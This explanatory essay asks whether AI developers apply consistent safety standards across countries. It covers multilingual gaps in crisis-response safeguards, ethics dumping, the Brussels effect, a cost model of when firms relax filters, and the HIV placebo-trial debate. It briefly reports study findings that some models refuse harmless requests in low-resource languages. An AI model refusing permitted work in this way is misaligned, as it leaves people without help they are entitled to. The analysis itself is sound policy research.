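# Do AI Developers Apply Consistent Safety Standards Across Countries and Markets?

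## What a consistent safety standard would be

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sell much the same products in most countries. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a conversation. A chatbot that can tutor a child can also give instructions for making a weapon or respond badly to someone in despair. Developers therefore use safeguards, which here means anything they do to prevent harm, from training the model to refuse some requests to answering complaints.

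The rules that bind AI developers differ between jurisdictions. The European Union has a general AI law, the AI Act. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias reports that only a few developing countries have adopted AI-specific regulation or are in the process of doing so. Yet some developing countries are very large markets. Dias ranks India second and Brazil third in use of ChatGPT, behind the United States, with 16 and 5.8 percent of its visitors. Whether a developer protects people in these countries as well as it protects people in the United States or France depends partly on what the developer does and partly on how we define equal protection.

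### Where safeguards sit

Some protections are trained into the model. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy. A developer that releases a single model worldwide provides the same safety training in every country; different training for Kenya, say, would mean maintaining a second model. But the same model may refuse a dangerous request in English and grant it in Bengali, even though nobody intended the difference. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested models in 12 South Asian languages and concluded that safety training does not reliably carry over from one language to another.

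The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and it is easy to change. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a new model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company addressed the problem largely by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site, and left changes to the model's training for later releases. Apps that other firms built on the model would presumably have lacked the fix unless those firms wrote similar instructions themselves.

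Filters, often called classifiers, are programs separate from the model that examine a conversation and block what looks dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic offered one model under two names. The public gets Claude Fable 5.1, where a detector screens all traffic for signs of computer hacking and passes suspicious conversations to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. Approved customers who work in security can get the same model without those blocks, as Claude Mythos 5.1. Such a filter is a divisible safeguard, meaning the developer can switch it on in one country and off in another without rebuilding the model. Filters also have linguistic limits. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two whose makers report coverage of 17 and 119 languages, but much of the multilingual training material for such filters is machine-translated from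 English examples.

The safeguards a person meets can depend on whether they reach a model through its public app or through the application programming interface (API), the direct connection on which other firms build their products. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five well-known models, asking each question 100 times through the app and 100 times through the API. On the questions clinicians had rated very high risk, the models answered directly in 24.8 percent of API responses and 4.6 percent of app responses. The researchers gave the API versions no system prompt, so products from firms that write one probably fall between these two rates.

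Usage rules, which bar customers from certain uses, can vary from contract to contract. Testing before release covers the languages and dangers testers choose. Redress after harm, through complaint channels, human review or a lawsuit, depends heavily on where the user lives, because an injured user needs a court or regulator with the means to act. Dias notes that developing countries have fewer resources for preventing and redressing harm from AI.

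### Four meanings of "consistent"

A safety standard is the level of protection a developer sets for itself or reaches. People who call for a consistent standard may want different things.

A consistent standard may mean the same written rule everywhere. OpenAI has published something close to this. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out red lines for every deployment of the company's models, including versions adapted for foreign governments. One of them rules out enabling mass surveillance. The company makes further promises, such as easy access to safety-critical information, only for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. The written rules therefore vary little by country, but they vary more between consumer products and other deployments.

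A consistent safety standard may mean using the same tests, with identical questions and marking for every country or language. Much testing does not do this. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations with people in distress, with the user's side written by clinicians. The best model met 88.4 percent of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4 percent. Every conversation is in English, so the scores don't measure how well the models respond to a user who writes in Hausa.

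Equal measured performance is a stronger demand, and whether a model meets it can depend on the test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested whether an identical prompt received the same safety judgment in every language, and found that it did only 12.8 percent of the time. The two studies used different tests, and their results need not conflict, because a model can fail equally often in two languages but on different prompts. Results also vary by chance, so one bad answer in one country is weak evidence of a lower standard there. In *EMPATH*, a test of emotional-support chatbots, Chacón Sartori (2026) repeated identical runs five times, and even the most consistent of three models had scores ranging from 2 to 10 on a ten-point measure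 of crisis handling.

In the most demanding sense, a consistent safety standard would mean that users face the same level of harm in every country. That level depends on what happens after the chatbot replies, and therefore on families, clinics and emergency services that no developer controls.

### A suicidal user in two countries

Suppose two adults tell the same chatbot that they want to die. One lives in Chicago and writes in English, while the other lives in rural Mexico and writes in Spanish.

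Under one rule for both users, the chatbot would withhold any method, acknowledge the distress and offer a helpline that works where the person lives. The application differs by country, since the American needs the number 988 and the Mexican needs a service such as Línea de la Vida. OpenAI follows a rule of this sort. *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that the company works with a partner, ThroughLine, to show helplines according to the user's location. If a developer follows such a rule, tests the chatbot for both countries with the same hundred messages, translated from English for Mexico, and marks the replies in the same way, it can truthfully say that it applies one rule and one test.

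The Spanish replies may still score worse. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, gave two models a message that hinted at mild depression and asked how likely they were, from 0 to 100, to recommend a therapist. ChatGPT-4o averaged 81 for the English message and 72 for the Chinese one, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 70 and 46. The results show that language alone can shift the advice, although they date from 2025 and come from older models, the message did not mention suicide, and the researchers had told the models to answer as a person from a given culture would.

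A good score on the translated messages would not be enough to show consistent safety, because translation preserves American ways of expressing despair. A Mexican user might instead write "ya no le veo sentido" (roughly, "I don't see the point any more"). Chacón Sartori, who works for the chatbot firm MindSurf, included such indirect phrases in EMPATH and required the chatbot to name a suitable Mexican service. A chatbot that understands the wording may still refer the user to a service in the wrong country. In a 2025 study, researchers at Wroclaw Medical University tested 29 chatbots, only five of them general-purpose models. The magazine Scienceline reported that 18 of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care first gave numbers for another country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* adds that only just over half could supply the right number even after the researchers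 entered a location.

Even if the developer closes the gap and the chatbot fails equally often in both countries, harm can remain unequal. It depends on the number of crisis conversations, multiplied by the share that the chatbot mishandles and the share of those failures that nobody else catches. Hypothetically, if each country has 10,000 crisis conversations and the failure rate is 2 percent, the chatbot mishandles 200 in each. If relatives, doctors or helplines catch 150 of these in the United States and 50 in Mexico, then 50 Americans and 150 Mexicans are left without help. To equalize the harm, the developer would have to cut its Mexican failure rate to a third of the American one. Actual differences in care between countries can be far larger. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearly half the world's people live in countries with fewer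 than one psychiatrist per 100,000 inhabitants, and that sub-Saharan Africa has fewer than one per 500,000.

Keeping harm equal across countries is probably too much to ask of a developer alone. It may be reasonable to expect a developer's safeguards to work equally well in every country, and a developer that offers only a uniform rule as proof of consistency has not examined whether they do.

### Why safeguards differ

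A developer may deliberately relax a safeguard to save money or win a customer. In 2026, while setting out the limits on its own national-security work, OpenAI accused other AI laboratories of reducing or removing their guardrails in such deployments and relying mainly on usage policies. OpenAI competes with these laboratories and did not name them. Some deliberate differences are easy to defend. For example, Anthropic's filter would block legitimate work by the security specialists who receive Mythos 5.1.

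Other differences follow from the law. OpenAI has promised to tell ChatGPT users, in the reply, when it has left something out because of a legal requirement. Age limits are a smaller example. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can alert a friend or relative after human reviewers judge that a user may be in serious danger. The contact must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea, where that is the age of legal adulthood.

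Safety standards can also become inconsistent through neglect, without anyone deciding that they should. Dias gives the example of a standard bias test that covers race, religion, disability and several other traits but omits caste. A developer could pass the test without learning how its model treats lower-caste Indians. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had begun localizing crisis resources in the United States and Europe and planned to reach other markets later. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) reported an overall 50 percent improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases in long conversations, with no breakdown by language or country.

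Neglect becomes a choice once a developer knows about a gap and leaves it open, though perhaps a defensible one if the money would protect more people elsewhere. Outsiders can usually measure the difference between markets, but they would need internal documents to establish the motive. Whether a gap is deliberate still matters, because a prohibition may stop a firm from weakening a filter on purpose but will not produce a missing test in Hausa.

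A difference may also mean stricter protection. Developers can add age checks where the law requires them, or use geoblocking to turn a function on or off depending on the user's location. They can also keep a product out of a country altogether, which prevents both its harms and its benefits there. Too much caution can itself be a defect. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that some models refused harmless requests in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing AI.

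### The comparison with clinical trials

Consumer chatbots have existed only since the early 2020s, so the record for judging their makers is short. Clinical research has a much longer one. For decades, drug companies from rich countries have tested medicines in poorer ones, where people have less legal protection and inspection is uneven, and regulators, courts and journals have documented what happened.

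Van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff (2026) draw the parallel explicitly in *Accounting for EU external effects*. They describe ethics dumping, the practice of carrying out research or data collection abroad that would be unacceptable at home. One of their examples is the antipsychotic drug Seroquel, whose placebo trials in patients with schizophrenia or acute mania took place almost exclusively in low- and middle-income countries because of strict laws in the European Union and the United States. With AI, they fear that developers will gather health data in Africa by methods that European law forbids in Europe, which is a narrower concern than how chatbot users are treated.

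The comparison with clinical trials is weak in several places. Doctors know who they enrol in a trial and can follow up afterwards, whereas a developer seldom learns what happened to a user after a chat ends. Most AI products, unlike drugs, can be sold without prior approval. A trial's sponsor also chooses the country, while a chatbot reaches most countries by default, so its developer can fail people in places it never chose to enter.

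### The two disputes

One dispute is over what developers will do when oversight is uneven. Pessimists expect regulatory arbitrage, in which firms choose where or how to operate to get the least demanding rules, and safeguards weaken wherever nobody checks. Others expect the Brussels effect, in which a strict market's rules spread because firms find it cheaper to follow them everywhere.

The other dispute is about what a developer owes people in different places. One view is that it owes everyone the best protection it provides anywhere. The other is that its obligations depend on local conditions, especially what people would have without the product. Doctors have debated this question for years while revising the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for medical research on people.

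## Whether uneven oversight lowers safeguards or raises them

The pessimistic prediction is called "ethics dumping". Bélisle-Pipon and Victor (2024), in *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, trace the phrase to trade, where a large firm "dumps" goods by undercutting local competitors for long enough to drive them out of the market. According to van Kolfschooten and colleagues, the European Commission coined the phrase in 2013. The Commission feared that European organizations would carry out ethically sensitive research in other countries "in a way that would not be accepted in Europe".

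### From drug trials to data

The early cases of ethics dumping come from medicine. In India, the International Agency for Research on Cancer ran trials of cervical cancer screening with the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues report that women in the comparison group received no screening, although effective methods existed, and that informed consent was missing. Liao and colleagues, in a 2023 study of China cited by Bélisle-Pipon and Victor, say ethics dumping is often an intentional way around the rules, but accept that researchers in an unfamiliar country may break ethical norms without realizing it.

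In 2019 the philosopher Luciano Floridi applied the idea to data. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues use his term "digital ethics dumping" to mean collecting data in poorer countries, by methods that Europeans would consider unethical at home, for use in richer countries.

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor apply the idea to AI much more broadly. In their view, developers dump ethics when they build their own values into a product and leave its users to deal with the consequences. People who write vague guidelines can do it too, as can institutions that install AI without evaluating it and governments that impose rules without consulting the people affected. One of their examples is a watermark that would have helped others recognize text written by ChatGPT. OpenAI worked on it for about a year, then held it back because almost 30 percent of the users it surveyed said they would be less likely to use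 ChatGPT with a watermark. That may have been irresponsible, but OpenAI withheld the watermark in every country. To explain differences between countries, we need the narrower meaning, in which a company does abroad what it would not or could not do at home.

### What European law leaves uncovered abroad

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues use the narrower meaning and begin with the demand for health data. A company that wants to train a diagnostic system needs many patient records, which are hard to get in Europe. Hospitals keep them in incompatible formats, and the owners of large collections ask high prices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, also prohibits processing health data except on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. The company may therefore turn to countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, where data law is weaker or poorly enforced.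 This is worthwhile only if Europe accepts a product built on records that the company could not lawfully have gathered there. They examine three European laws and conclude that none of them bars such a product.

The GDPR covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, and it covers companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. If an American company collects the records of Kenyan patients in Kenya and trains a model on them in the United States, neither rule protects the patients. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues say that this gap also frees developers based in the EU. That is hard to reconcile with the rule on establishments, which depends on where the company is active, regardless of where the patient lives. A Berlin company that directs the collection from its Berlin office would seem to fall under the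 GDPR. The gap probably exists mainly for companies that collect data and train models through organizations outside Europe.

The AI Act reaches further in one respect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that it applies to providers that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are established, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. The American company would have to comply before selling its diagnostic system to a German hospital, but the company's duties would mostly concern the quality of the system and the data. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues object that the Act sets no ethical standard for how a developer obtained records abroad and gives the Kenyan patients no right to share in the benefits.

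The Medical Devices Regulation, which covers medical software as well as equipment, comes closest to protecting people outside Europe. If a manufacturer relies on a clinical investigation, the investigation must follow the Declaration of Helsinki. But not every AI device needs a clinical investigation, and the Helsinki requirement does not cover records from health apps, commercial partners or observational studies. The manufacturer must hand over a summary of safety and clinical performance, but not the full training data.

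The law therefore leaves a gap, but there is little evidence that European rules push companies to exploit it. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues describe Facebook's Free Basics, which from 2016 gave people in more than twenty African countries free access to a selection of websites, and Google's free Wi-Fi in Lagos. They concede that such projects may not result directly from EU regulation, and Free Basics began two years before the GDPR took effect. They also report that foreign companies give African governments free technology in exchange for citizens' data, though they acknowledge that secrecy about training data and contracts makes the full extent of the practice hard to trace. The companies would have reason to do this even if Europe had no data law, since the data are cheap and valuable.

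One part of the AI Act may discourage developers from moving data collection outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the draft Act required data for high-risk systems, which include most medical AI, to take account of the geographical setting where the systems would be used. A developer that trained a system only on data from Kenyan patients would struggle to show that it suits German ones. Foreign records are therefore more useful for supplementing European data, or for the early stages of training, than for replacing European data.

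Poorer countries do not always have weaker AI regulation. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 people who work on AI ethics for *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, which criticizes the use of "Global South" as shorthand for countries that are behind in AI and its regulation. Brazil's lower house approved an AI bill in September 2021, almost three years before the EU's AI Act entered into force. A company that wants lax rules would have to look at each country's laws and how they are enforced.

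### The Brussels effect

The rival prediction comes from Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, who argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU exports its standards to the rest of the world without needing treaties or other countries' cooperation. Bradford calls it the de facto Brussels effect when companies follow European rules everywhere because that is cheaper, and the de jure Brussels effect when foreign governments adopt similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply lobby for them.

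She does not expect it to happen with every rule. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), she lists five conditions that must all hold. The jurisdiction needs a consumer market too large for companies to ignore, institutions able to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The targets must be inelastic, meaning they cannot easily move away. Capital can leave a country with burdensome rules, but 450 million European consumers will stay. Finally, the company's production or conduct must be non-divisible, meaning the company prefers to work the same way in every market.

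Bradford says that this last condition matters most in her theory and can have several sources. It can be legal, since two companies cannot merge in only one country. It can be technical, when engineers cannot easily separate the service for one market from the service for another. Often it is economic, when a company could make two versions but would lose the savings from making one. Reputation can have the same result, since some companies cannot risk letting customers elsewhere think that they matter less than Europeans. Bradford therefore argues that when her conditions hold, the strictest regulator's rules prevail across markets. She rejects the assumption that globalization leads to a race to the bottom, in which countries compete by weakening their rules.

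Large language models seem to fit this theory well, because building a second model for other countries would be expensive. If European law required a change in a model's safety training, users in Nairobi would get the change too, even without a Kenyan law or inspector. It would protect them only to the extent that it works in the languages they use.

The Brussels effect is distinct from the legal reach of European law. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use the phrase loosely for several things, including laws that expressly apply outside the EU. The AI Act binds an American developer that sells in France, but it does so to protect people in France. People in Kenya benefit only if the developer chooses, for its own reasons, to treat them the same way.

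Ethics dumping and the Brussels effect can also occur together. The AI Act mostly regulates what a finished product does, while the worry about health data is about how a company makes it. A company could sell the same carefully tested diagnostic system in every country and still have trained it on health records that Africans never agreed to give. The economies of scale that Bradford describes do little to prevent this, because a company can collect data in another country without making a second version of the product.

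### Which AI safeguards would spread

Siegmann and Anderljung made the most detailed attempt to apply Bradford's theory to AI. They analyzed the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and concluded that parts of it would likely have a de facto effect.

In their account, the company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it has already paid the fixed costs of a compliant product and must choose what to sell elsewhere. Selling the compliant version everywhere may bring in less revenue if customers outside Europe like it less, and may add compliance costs for each additional customer. Selling a different version elsewhere avoids those losses, but the company must then maintain two products, identify which customers get which, and show separately that the second one meets other countries' rules. It will choose a single version if that earns more profit outside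 the EU.

Much depends on how early the two versions would have to diverge, or "fork", as Siegmann and Anderljung call it. A rule about training data forces an early fork, since the developer would need to collect different data and train a second model. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself as a machine allows a late fork, because the developer can use the user's IP address to show the notice only in Europe. Tesla did something similar in 2019, when it limited Autopilot in Europe through a software update to comply with revised driver-assistance rules and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

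Developers could vary most of a chatbot's safeguards, such as system prompts, filters and age checks, by market late in development. Maintaining a second version without them would therefore cost little, so expense alone gives developers little reason to keep them everywhere. Refusals trained into the model are much harder, though not impossible, to vary by market. If a developer can weaken them with a small amount of additional training, the second version becomes cheap as well. Siegmann and Anderljung leave open how far such adjustments can replace changes to the underlying model.

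The cost of human review grows with the number of users. Facebook employed between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to a 2021 estimate. A company that had built a review system for Europe would save a good deal by not hiring the staff to run it elsewhere. By contrast, documentation such as a test report written for European regulators costs almost nothing to publish worldwide.

They expected some general-purpose models to show a Brussels effect, depending on whether the final law covered them and whether compliance required changes to their basic training. The law now covers these models. They thought bans were less likely to spread, because a company can withdraw a banned product from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

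The history of the GDPR offers some evidence for both sides. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 thesis which found that 58 percent of popular websites offered Americans two of the rights that the GDPR gives Europeans, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. That is a substantial spread, given that the law did not require sites to offer Americans these rights, but 42 percent of the sites did not offer both.

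### A worked illustration

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a developer must provide a safeguard in a strict market and is deciding whether to relax it in a weakly regulated one. It will do so if

*saving > cost of a separate version + expected penalty + loss of reputation.*

The saving includes lower running costs and extra revenue from customers who dislike the safeguard. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The figures below are in arbitrary units of money and are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

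| Safeguard | Saving | Separate version | Expected penalty | Loss of reputation | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that is cheap to switch off | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | Relax |
| Refusal trained into the model | 10 | 60 | 0.5 | 3 | 63.5 | Keep |

The developer gains 4.5 by switching off the filter but would lose 53.5 by training a second model without the refusal. The market is the same in both rows, with a weak regulator and indifferent customers, so people there lose the filter and keep the refusal for purely technical reasons.

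For the developer to keep the filter, the expected penalty would have to rise from 0.5 to more than 5 if nothing else changed. With a fine of 10, the regulator would have to catch and punish the developer more than half the time, instead of one time in twenty. Alternatively, the loss of reputation would have to rise from 3 to more than 7.5. Siegmann and Anderljung think AI companies may be especially exposed to this kind of loss, because journalists are eager to criticize them and their own employees sometimes protest. They compare these companies to Nestlé, which has faced criticism for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. But customers and employees can only object to a double standard they know about, and people in one country can't easily see that a filter is missing in another.

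The trained-in refusal is less secure than the table suggests. Suppose there are ten weakly regulated markets instead of one, and the developer can serve them all with the same second model. In each market it saves 10 and loses 3.5 in penalties and reputation, a gain of 6.5. The total gain is 65, which exceeds the second model's cost of 60, so the developer drops the refusal in all ten. Siegmann and Anderljung argue more generally that a Brussels effect becomes less likely as the market outside the EU grows. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at no less than 15 percent, with estimates of about 20 and 22 percent. That is too much for most companies to give up, but it leaves roughly four-fifths of the market elsewhere.

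The model simplifies by assuming that a developer knows what its safeguards cost and save, and cares about nothing else. But a developer may keep a safeguard because it thinks doing so is right, or lack one because nobody thought of it.

### Leaving the strict market

A developer can also stop selling in the strict market. Suppose it earns 50 there before the cost of safeguards, and a second model is too expensive to consider. If it leaves, it no longer needs the trained-in refusal anywhere and gains 6.5 in the single weak market of the first example. It will therefore stay as long as the safeguard costs it less than 43.5 in the strict market. At a cost of 45, it would still make a profit of 5 there but would earn more by leaving. People in the strict market would then have no product, while those in the weak market would use it without the safeguard.

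Bradford thinks few global companies can afford to abandon Europe. Reuters reported in May 2023 that OpenAI's chief executive had warned the company might leave the EU if its regulations proved too burdensome, but OpenAI was still serving European users more than two years later. Companies are more likely to delay European launches than to leave. Siegmann and Anderljung expect some companies to launch elsewhere first and take on the cost of European compliance later, and they expect smaller companies to find this cost hardest to bear.

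Politicians and companies often make the broader claim that strict rules drive AI development to other countries. Abiri (2025) collects examples in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. At a Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years, but the measure did not become law.

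The costs behind this argument are real. The Commission estimated that the draft AI Act would add 6 to 10 percent to investment in high-risk systems. It called this a theoretical maximum because the estimate assumed that companies did not already meet any of the requirements. A study for the Commission put the figure as high as 17 percent. It is reasonable to expect that higher costs will lead some investors to put their money elsewhere.

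Abiri replies that the supposed reward for deregulation does not last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains a lead of months at most. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. This argument is weaker because, as he acknowledges, much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. The evidence from data protection is mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung cite interviews with German start-ups that left it unclear whether the GDPR had helped or hindered innovation, and other research that found it favoured large companies.

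The AI Act applies to products sold in the EU wherever the developer built them, so a company that moves its laboratory from Paris to Texas but keeps selling to French customers escapes very little. The threat to relocate is therefore much stronger against laws that apply where developers work than against those that apply where customers live.

Abiri's main worry is that governments may each weaken their rules for fear that another will do so first. This could undermine the Brussels effect, because a strict market that relaxes its rules no longer has strict rules to export. Bradford's theory and the cost model above both take the strict market's rules as given, so neither accounts for this possibility.

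### Loopholes and weak enforcement

Regulatory arbitrage can also cause harm at home. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) look for ways around the EU's AI Act as a security researcher looks for flaws in software, concentrating on conduct that obeys the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. For example, a company might move training out of the EU because it is unsettled whether European copyright law covers training done elsewhere. It might run an AI system abroad and have a person there make the final decision about a European customer, then argue that nobody in the EU had used the system's output. Or it might present a product for schools, which would count as high-risk, as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education.

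In most of these cases, Europeans lose protection. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, sees a similar danger within the EU, where companies could choose the member state with the most convenient supervised testing scheme. The EU can therefore be less strict in practice than its laws suggest, and a safeguard that a company avoids providing there will not spread to other markets.

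The evidence for such manoeuvres is still mostly by analogy. Yew and colleagues say the Act is too new for them to be well documented, so they rely on older cases from other industries. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that fell outside the legal definition. They also describe a manoeuvre that failed, at least at first. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because it processed the data on remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the claim.

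Enforcement is another weakness in the convergence argument. Siegmann and Anderljung accept that without it, companies could ignore the rules even in Europe. They cite a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which found that 98 percent of the major GDPR cases referred to Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. According to AI World's summary of research on the AI Act's reach abroad, Czerniawski (2024) found that authorities had persistent difficulty enforcing the GDPR outside the EU and expects the same for the AI Act.

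Other scholars doubt that the Act will become a global standard, or that it should. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, considers the law important but thinks its global reach will probably be limited. AI World reports that Almada and Radu (2024) fear that countries which copy the Act will adopt an approach designed for product safety, and end up with weaker protection of rights than the EU itself intended. Convergence also burdens small countries. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes Guatemalan companies that must invest heavily in compliance or give up the European market, and that may then press their own government to impose the same rules on everyone. It warns of regulatory imperialism and a wider gap between rich and poor countries. Rules written for European conditions could well protect Guatemalans better than no rules, but Guatemalans would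 have had no say in them.

### Evidence that would favour each prediction

A safeguard being the same everywhere does not by itself show a Brussels effect. OpenAI, for example, began training its models not to give instructions for self-harm more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. The company had other reasons for this training, which would probably have reached every country even if the EU had never legislated.

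Timing would be better evidence. The convergence prediction would gain support if developers introduced a safeguard when a European rule took effect and provided it at the same time in countries with no such rule. The support would be stronger if the safeguard was expensive and easy to switch off, because the cost of a second version could not then explain why developers provided it in those countries too. Developers' response to the EU repealing or postponing a rule would also be useful evidence. If they then remove the safeguard in every country, European law was probably their reason for keeping it, but if they keep it, they have some other reason.

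If the pessimists are right, safeguards will be weaker where the law or its enforcement is weaker. One way to test this would be to compare users who write in the same language under different regulators, such as Portuguese speakers in Lisbon and Luanda. If a filter on the same model blocked a dangerous request in Lisbon and let it through in Luanda, language could not explain the difference. The cost model also predicts that developers will first drop safeguards that are cheap to switch off and expensive to run, in places where few outsiders would notice. If developers leave such safeguards on in weakly regulated countries year after year, the pessimists have overestimated the temptation to remove them or underestimated the other reasons to keep them.

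For health data, the relevant evidence would be contracts, consent forms and records of where companies obtained their training data. If companies shifted data collection towards poorer countries after a European rule took effect, that would support van Kolfschooten and colleagues, particularly if the shift was larger among companies that sell in Europe than among those that do not. If both groups collected equal numbers of African records on equally poor terms, European law would be an unlikely cause, though the practice would be no less objectionable.

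## One standard or local standards: the dispute over placebo trials

What companies owe people who live under weak oversight is a question that evidence of the companies' behavior cannot settle. Doctors have argued over a similar question since the 1990s, when researchers wanted to test a cheap way to stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies, even though an expensive treatment already worked. They disagreed about whether the standard of care, meaning the treatment a trial's comparison group receives, should be the best available anywhere or whatever the women would have received locally.

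### The zidovudine trials

The expensive treatment used zidovudine (AZT). *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1 with zidovudine* (1994) reported the ACTG 076 trial, which enrolled 477 pregnant women with HIV. Women in the treatment group took zidovudine five times a day during pregnancy and received it by drip during labour, and their babies then took it every six hours for six weeks. The other women received a placebo. Among the 363 births for which the researchers could establish the baby's HIV status, 13 babies in the zidovudine group and 40 in the placebo group had the virus. The estimated infection rates at 18 months were 8.3 percent with zidovudine and 25.5 percent with the placebo, so the drug prevented about two-thirds of infections.

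Rich countries soon adopted this regimen, but most poor ones could not. It cost about $800 per mother, in countries that spent an average of $8 per person on health care, according to the philosopher Alex John London's *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research* (2001). Other obstacles would have remained even if the drugs had been free. Many women first saw a doctor late in pregnancy, and few clinics had the staff and equipment the regimen required. Mothers also had to avoid breastfeeding, which was unrealistic where clean water for infant formula was scarce.

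A panel of experts convened by the World Health Organization recommended testing a simpler regimen against a placebo. According to *Ethics in international health research*, researchers then began 18 trials of antiretroviral drugs, 15 of them with placebo groups. They used placebos for practical reasons. Nobody expected a short course to work as well as the full one, so a health ministry that could not afford the full course mainly needed to know whether the short one was better than nothing, and by how much. A placebo trial could answer this with fewer women and in less time, because a large difference is easier to detect than a small one.

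*Short-course zidovudine for perinatal HIV-1 transmission in Bangkok, Thailand* (Shaffer, Chuachoowong and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial of 397 pregnant women. They took either a placebo or zidovudine tablets twice a day from the 36th week of pregnancy, then every three hours during labour. The researchers supplied infant formula and asked the mothers not to breastfeed. Eighteen babies in the zidovudine group and 37 in the placebo group had HIV, which gave estimated rates of 9.4 and 18.9 percent. The short course roughly halved the risk, though the reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 15 to 71 percent. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the course cost $50, which Thailand could afford, but African countries would have more difficulty and might need aid.

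These figures support one argument for the placebo group. If the researchers had given every woman in Bangkok the short course and compared the result with the 25.5 percent infection rate in the placebo group of ACTG 076, they would have concluded that the short course prevented 63 percent of infections instead of 50. The estimate would have been too high because untreated women in Bangkok were less likely to infect their babies than untreated women in ACTG 076. But if the women in the Bangkok placebo group had received the short course too, about 19 fewer babies would probably have had HIV.

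Another Thai trial did not use a placebo. *Shortened Zidovudine Regimens to Prevent Mother-to-Child Transmission of HIV Type 1* (Lallemant et al., 2000) compared a regimen close to that of ACTG 076 with shorter ones. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, reports that 1,437 women took part at 27 hospitals in northern Thailand. Shortening treatment for only the mother or only the baby made no clear difference, but shortening both raised the infection rate from 4 to 11 percent. The trial needed more than three times as many women as the one in Bangkok, partly because it compared four regimens instead of two.

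### The case for one standard

In September 1997, Marcia Angell attacked the placebo trials in a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*. She started from equipoise, genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. Without that uncertainty, a researcher who randomly assigns patients knowingly gives some of them the worse treatment. She argued that after ACTG 076 nobody had good reason to think a placebo was as good as zidovudine, so the comparison group should have received the best known treatment.

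Angell rejected the argument that the placebo trials were excusable because the women's own clinics offered no treatment. The US Public Health Service had used similar reasoning in its Tuskegee study, which followed 412 poor black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 and left them untreated even after penicillin became widely available. Defenders of that study had argued that the men would probably not have been treated anyway.

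Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, made a similar case in the same issue. Earlier that year, in a letter to the US government, Public Citizen had estimated that the placebo trials could lead to up to 1,002 avoidable infant deaths. The group also pointed out that the two US-funded trials within the United States gave every woman effective drugs. It did not object to research on cheaper treatment, provided researchers compared one plausible treatment with another, as Lallemant and colleagues did.

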